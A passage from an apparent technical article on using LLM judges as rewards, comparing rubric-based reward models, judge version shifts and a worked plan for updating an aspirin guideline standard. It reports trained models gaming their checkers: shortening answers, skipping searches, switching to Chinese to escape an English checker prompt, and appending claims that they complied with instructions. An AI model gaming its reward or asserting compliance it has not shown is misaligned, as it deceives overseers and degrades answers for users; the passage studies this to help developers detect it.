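GPT-4o mini gave a stronger signal, but the trained model found ways to exploit it. Average answer length fell from 394 characters to 130, because shorter answers make fewer claims that can be contradicted. A penalty raised the average to 216, but the model then gave 98 percent of its answers without searching. A bonus for searching fixed that but reduced the average to 141 characters. Later the model started answering in Chinese, which the checker's English prompt didn't cover, until the researchers told the model to use English.

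Ji and colleagues conclude that a checker is trainable if its verdicts vary on the model's own answers without being too favorable. The evidence for the limit on how favorable verdicts can be is weak. They ran each setup once, the small classifier's lead over GPT-4o mini is within the noise, and the model with the collapsed checker did just as well on answer quality. The same classifier also marked 85.3 percent of another model's claims as supported, but that model did not reach the final stage of hacking. The collapse and the shortcuts are clearer findings, and accuracy on a fixed test set would not have revealed either.

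### An accurate judge can train a worse model

ReVeR writes its rubric from the user's instruction alone. It separates hard rules, which an answer meets or fails, from principles, which get 0 to 100 points. With $H$ for the hard rules and $Q$ for the principles, the score is

$$S = \sum_{i \in H} s_i + \frac{1}{101\,|Q|}\sum_{j \in Q} s_j$$

The principles together always count for less than 1, so meeting one more hard rule outweighs any difference in style. The judge can also run a short program to check word limits and similar rules.

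Liu and Wang compared two versions of ReVeR with two rubric-based judges that compare answers in pairs. The first column shows how well the rubrics for instruction-following tasks matched rubrics by experts. The last two show the average test score of the trained model, which started at 53.9:

| Reward model | Match with expert rubrics (F1) | Preference accuracy | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
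| Rubric-RM | 32.2 | 63.9 | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| Rubric-ARM | 34.9 | 66.3 | 55.5 | 51.8 |
| ReVeR | 46.3 | 68.1 | 57.9 | 56.6 |
| ReVeR, rubric writer trained further | 38.1 | 69.1 | 57.4 | 57.4 |

Further training improved ReVeR's preference accuracy but made its rubrics less like the experts'. The rubric writer earned a reward only if the preferred answer scored strictly higher than the other, and graded principles can break ties that hard rules leave. The share of hard rules fell from 66.1 to 52.5 percent, as general qualities such as accuracy replaced explicit requirements such as "write entirely in Spanish". A system trained this way to write criteria for a guideline could lose the guideline's exclusions even as its preference accuracy improves.

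Rubric-ARM was more accurate than Rubric-RM, but GRPO training with it made the model worse. The model had learned to endorse its own answers. Of its 541 IFEval answers, 133 ended with a summary or self-assessment and 56 explicitly claimed to comply with the instructions, compared with 10 and 1 for the original model. DPO training with the same judge did not make the model worse, perhaps because DPO chose among answers that the original model had already written, while GRPO kept drawing new answers from the model as it changed.

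A model trained on guidelines could learn to add "This advice follows the 2022 recommendation" no matter what it advises. A program can't check that claim as easily as it can check a word count, but the developer can delete such sentences before the judge sees the answer.

A second judge also helps to detect these problems. In *Autorubric* (2026), a trained model's score rose by 0.039 when graded by the judge used in its training and by 0.023 when graded by another. The second judge graded newly written answers, so chance may explain some of the difference. Several judges can also supply the reward. Liu, Harrington and colleagues found in *Judging the Judges* (2026) that averaging the judges' scores did no better than using the best single judge, but that giving confident judges more weight and leaving out answers on which the judges strongly disagreed did better than any judge alone.

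### The same standard with a different judge

Developers also replace the judge itself, sometimes because they have no choice. *QUBRIC* (2026) notes that the provider has since retired Claude Sonnet 4, the judge in its main evaluation. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, measured what such a replacement does while the prompt and the standard stay the same. They had older and newer versions of three open models score several hundred machine-learning research proposals:

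| Replacement | Change in average score | Top 30% that changed | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.11 SD stricter, possibly noise | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 59% | 86% |

Some of the turnover in the top 30 percent is random, since the selection changes even when the same judge scores everything twice. On top of this random turnover, the new versions added 12 points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

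Zhang and Yang describe a judge version $v$ with the formula

$$s_v(x) = g_v\big(w_v^{\top} z(x) + b_v\big)$$

where $z(x)$ stands for the judge's assessments of proposal $x$ on each criterion, $w_v$ for their weights, $b_v$ for general leniency and $g_v$ for the conversion into a score. A change in $b_v$ moves all scores in the same direction. A change in $w_v$ reorders the proposals. If $g_v$ becomes flat, different proposals get the same score. This happened to Mistral, which gave 93 percent of them a single value but still wrote specific comments on each.

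Their compatibility test takes about 200 calls on a fixed set of examples. It asks three questions in order:

1. Has the score collapsed? If one value accounts for more than half of the scores, or the judge barely separates sound proposals from flawed ones, the developer should withhold the new judge.
2. Has the order changed by more than it does between repeated runs of either version? If so, the developer should rescore the old answers or keep the old judge.
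3. Does the new judge put more than 10 percent of the examples on the other side of the cut-off? If so, the developer should calibrate, which means converting the new scores to the old scale.

Zhang and Yang set these thresholds after seeing much of their data, then tried the rule on two new pairs. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, and the rule prescribed calibration. On the larger set of proposals, calibration reduced disagreement at the cut-off from 33 to 19 percent. The rule also prescribed calibration for a pair of DeepSeek models, but nobody checked that result on the larger set. Calibration can't restore the old order. On the larger set, even Qwen's order changed more than it varied between repeated runs, so a developer who depends on individual scores should probably rescore in that case too.

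A revised standard should change the scores of the answers it affects, while a new judge should leave scores alone. If both change together, the average can't distinguish them. Suppose a developer scores the same 200 answers about aspirin in all four combinations and gets these averages:

| | 2016 edition | 2022 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 6.8 | 5.9 |
| New judge | 7.3 | 6.2 |

Someone who replaced the guideline and the judge at once would see the average score drop from 6.8 to 6.2. The revision alone lowered it by 0.9 points, but the new judge's leniency hid a third of that drop. Developers should therefore get the new edition working before they replace the judge.

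### Updating the aspirin standard step by step

The update from the 2016 to the 2022 edition could go as follows, with the same judge throughout.

1. Add the new text. The developer stores the 2022 edition with its start date, marks the 2016 edition as replaced, and keeps it for questions about earlier advice. The evidence for this step is good, since selecting by date worked almost perfectly for French tax law.

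2. Derive the criteria again. The criteria change for every age group, except the one on bleeding. Experiments show that faulty criteria can reject nearly every correct answer, so a clinician should check the changed lines against the text. How many clinicians have to approve them is a matter of judgement.

3. Run swap tests on the changed clauses. For patients aged 45, 55, 62 and 72, the judge scores the same answers under both editions and under an invented one. If it gets all of 60 independent pairs right, its true failure rate is below 5 percent with 95 percent confidence. The case for swap tests rests on evidence, but whether 5 percent is low enough depends on the harm a wrong answer can do.

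4. Run regression tests on the unchanged clauses. Verdicts on the bleeding criterion, and on patients who have already had a heart attack, should stay the same. The developer also scores these answers twice under the 2016 edition to measure random variation. There is evidence that harmless rewording can change verdicts, so this step is necessary. The choice of clauses to test is a judgement.

5. Recalibrate the cut-offs. If patients see only answers above a certain score, the developer sets that limit again with answers that experts have labeled under the 2022 edition. Restoring the old average would be a mistake, because outdated answers are supposed to lose points. The limit also shouldn't follow every small fluctuation. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) gives an example in which one or two items would have moved a safety judge's threshold without any real change in the judge. The evidence comes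 from replaced judges, and applying it to a replaced document is a judgement.

6. Pass the change on. Reranking can start the same day. For training, the developer puts the 2022 text in the prompt to obtain more answers like Answer B, has the judge select the best, and trains on them without the text. Gaebler and colleagues left out such extra instructions in the same way, and they trained a separate model from the same starting point for each version of the reward. Starting from a model that never trained on the 2016 scores should leave less of the old advice behind, though it costs more. Either way, the developer removes the old aspirin examples, watches answer length and claims of compliance, and repeats the general safety tests. The warnings rest on evidence. The training plan is a judgement, since nobody has tested one on a reversed standard.

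7. Record which edition produced which score. Each entry lists the edition, the versions of the criteria, the prompt and the judge, the date, and the model that wrote the answer. The next time the Task Force revises its advice, the developer can use these entries to find the training examples to remove. No experiment supports this step, but Li and colleagues call for continuous monitoring of medical language models instead of a single evaluation, and scores from different months are comparable only if the developer knows what produced them.
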